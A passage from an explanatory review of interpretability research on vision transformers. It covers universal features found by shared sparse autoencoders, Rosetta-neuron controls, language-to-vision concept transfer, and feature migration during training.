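To find out which entries are universal, the team calculated how evenly each entry's activity is divided among the three networks. This score, a normalised entropy, is 1 for an entry that is active equally often in all three, 0.63 (ln 2 / ln 3) for one active equally often in two, and 0 for one active in only one. More than 1,000 entries scored close to 1, and a second group clustered around 0.6. The shared entries included colours, thin wiry objects, bolts, dogs' faces and the open jaws of animals.

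An even division does not mean that the networks respond to the same thing. If an entry is active on 100 patches in each network, but never on the same patches, it still scores 1. The team therefore also measured co-firing, the share of an entry's activations in one network that occur on patches where it is active in the other two as well:

| Network | Variance explained (%) | Co-firing (%) | Entries also found in a separate dictionary (%) |
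|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 77 | 26.6 | 26 |
| SigLIP | 61 | 34.4 | 23 |
| ViT | 59 | 32.6 | 38 |

About 100 of the most important entries co-fired more than half the time. Thasarathan and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.63 between how much an entry co-fires and how much it contributes to the reconstruction. Part of this correlation comes from how the two quantities are measured, since an entry that is active on more patches has more chances to co-fire and also has a higher average activation.

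### Shared by design, or because of the data?

Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge that the training loss rewards entries that help reconstruct the activations of all three networks. The loss can also make different features look like one. Suppose SigLIP has a single feature for dogs, while DINOv2 has separate features for fur, (1, 0), and snouts, (0, 1). A shared "dog" entry could use the direction (1, 1) in DINOv2's decoder and reconstruct its activations for typical dogs quite well, although DINOv2 has no single feature for dogs.

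As a check, the team trained a separate autoencoder on each network and paired its entries with those of the shared dictionary. The last column of the table gives the share of pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5. This share was zero for random directions, so the shared dictionary recovered some of what the separate ones found. The percentages are low, but the other entries aren't necessarily artefacts, because even two ordinary dictionaries for the same network differ between runs. The comparison needs that difference as a baseline. Counting the entries that match a separately learned feature in all three networks at once would also be more convincing.

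Rosetta neurons avoid this problem because nobody trains the networks to agree. The matching rule could still find pairs by chance, so Dravid and colleagues ran two controls. Untrained networks produced few matches, and the number did not rise steadily with network size. Shuffling the positions in one trained network's activations, which preserves each neuron's range of values but breaks the link to the picture, left only about 20 to 100 matches. They also compared OpenCLIP with DINOv2 on both real and generated pictures. The generated pictures gave about 93 percent as many matches as the real ones, and most of the matches were the same, so using generated pictures is not the main cause of the matches.

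These controls show that the agreement is real, but not why it occurs. The features might be useful for seeing in general, or they might reflect what people tend to photograph. For example, anglers often pose with the tench they catch, so a network trained on such photographs may learn to represent hands and shirts alongside the fish. All the image networks in *Rosetta Neurons* except CLIP learned from ImageNet. CLIP shows that the agreement extends beyond one dataset, but its training images also came from the web.

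The budget model assumes that the networks learn from comparable data and therefore rank features similarly, so it can't settle the question. Thasarathan and colleagues tested their dictionary on close-ups of textures and photographs of celebrities, and it still reconstructed much of the networks' activity. This shows that the dictionary generalises to new pictures, but the networks were the same, so it doesn't show that a network trained on different pictures would learn the same features. A better experiment would train identical networks on very different images, such as street scenes and microscope slides, and compare them with different networks trained on the same images.

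### Networks trained without text

CLIP's most striking features seem more abstract than those of DINOv2, which learned without captions. "Abstract" can mean that a network groups pictures by subject even when they look different, such as a place's flag and its skyline, or that it recognises the subject's written name, which is a separate ability.

In the shared dictionary, one entry that was active mainly in SigLIP, which learned from captions, responded to both star shapes and the word "star" on signs and bottle caps. Another responded to musical instruments and printed musical notes. The entries specific to DINOv2 responded to geometric features, including lines converging with distance, tilted views, the corners of boxes and the brims of domes.

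One would expect this if captions teach a network to connect words with things. However, the star entry also responded to images with only some of the word's letters, and there was no control with unrelated words, so it's unclear how much the response depends on meaning. These are also selected examples, and DINOv2 may represent stars with a different entry.

CLIP and DINOv2 may both group images by subject, but to different degrees. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature for Brazil that had no good counterpart in DINOv2, though DINOv2 does have features for kinds of animals and objects. Training may explain the difference. CLIP learns from captions, and two captions that mention Brazil can connect a photograph of a flag with one of a skyline. DINOv2 learns by matching crops of the same picture, which does little to connect the two photographs.

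Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared CLIP and DINOv2 with I-JEPA, which learns without text by predicting representations of hidden parts of a picture. They used a linear map to connect each network to the language model Gemma 2 2B. They trained the map so that Gemma gave good answers about pictures, and so that a sparse autoencoder trained on Gemma's text activations could reconstruct the map's output vectors. This let them describe image patches with the autoencoder's existing labels, such as "cat".

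They took the most active features whose labels named an object in the picture, and checked whether the patch that activated each one lay inside the object's outline box. They also edited the patches covering an object to make the language model omit it or describe something else. Another language model scored each edit from 0 for failure to 2 for a success that left the rest of the description accurate:

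| Image network | Correct location (%) | Removing an object | Replacing an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 20.1 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| I-JEPA | 70.2 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| DINOv2 | 92.7 | 1.43 | 1.46 |

DINOv2's patch tokens therefore contain enough information for a linear map to match them to labelled concepts in the right places. This doesn't mean its features are more abstract than CLIP's. When CLIP activated "cat" on a background patch, the label was still right for the whole image. High-norm patch tokens may explain some of these location errors.

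The map learned from over a million image-text pairs, so the result also does not show that DINOv2 and the language model share features naturally. Without the reconstruction reward, DINOv2's scores fell to 0.22 for removal and 0.06 for replacement. Kravets and colleagues also changed answers by adding directions for sadness and danger to image patches showing a dog, but those directions came from the language model, so they are not evidence that the image network represents either idea.

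The evidence that networks trained without text group images by meaning is fairly good for everyday objects and weaker for broad subjects like a country. The evidence for features that link a thing to its written name comes from networks trained with captions. Showing DINOv2 and CLIP the same written words would test more directly whether such features depend on training with captions.

### How features develop during training

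All these comparisons use fully trained networks. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) tracked features in a small vision transformer as it trained on labeled ImageNet images for 300 epochs. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder, with 960 dictionary entries, on the CLS token at each layer and checkpoint they examined.

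To look for a feature in another layer or checkpoint, one study applied the feature's original autoencoder there and also searched the autoencoder trained there for the entry with the most similar activations across images. It kept the higher of the two rank correlations. A feature counted as having migrated if the layer where it was easiest to detect shifted by more than one layer during training.

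Features moved between layers mostly early in training, and mostly towards the input. At most 4 percent of the features from any layer and checkpoint moved deeper, while the average shift in the most affected early layers was about 2.5 layers towards the input. Deeper layers settled first and were the most stable. Features also became more specialised. Of the active features examined, 70 of 825 (8 percent) from the first pass were specific to one class, compared with 461 of 1,406 (33 percent) at the end of training.

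A feature that migrates may still be present in its old layer. The residual stream carries information forward, so if layer 3 learns to compute a feature that only layer 6 computed before, the feature becomes detectable in both layers and its average position moves towards the input. The scores may also overstate continuity, because the best of 960 candidates will look fairly similar even by chance.

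Järve and colleagues trained one network per dataset and did not match features between networks, so their results do not directly show when recurring features form. The late growth of class-specific features suggests that the features most networks share, such as colours and simple textures, might form early, and that networks might diverge as they specialise. But networks trained on the same classes might also converge on the same specialised features. Applying the Rosetta matching rule to successive checkpoints from two training runs would show which happens.
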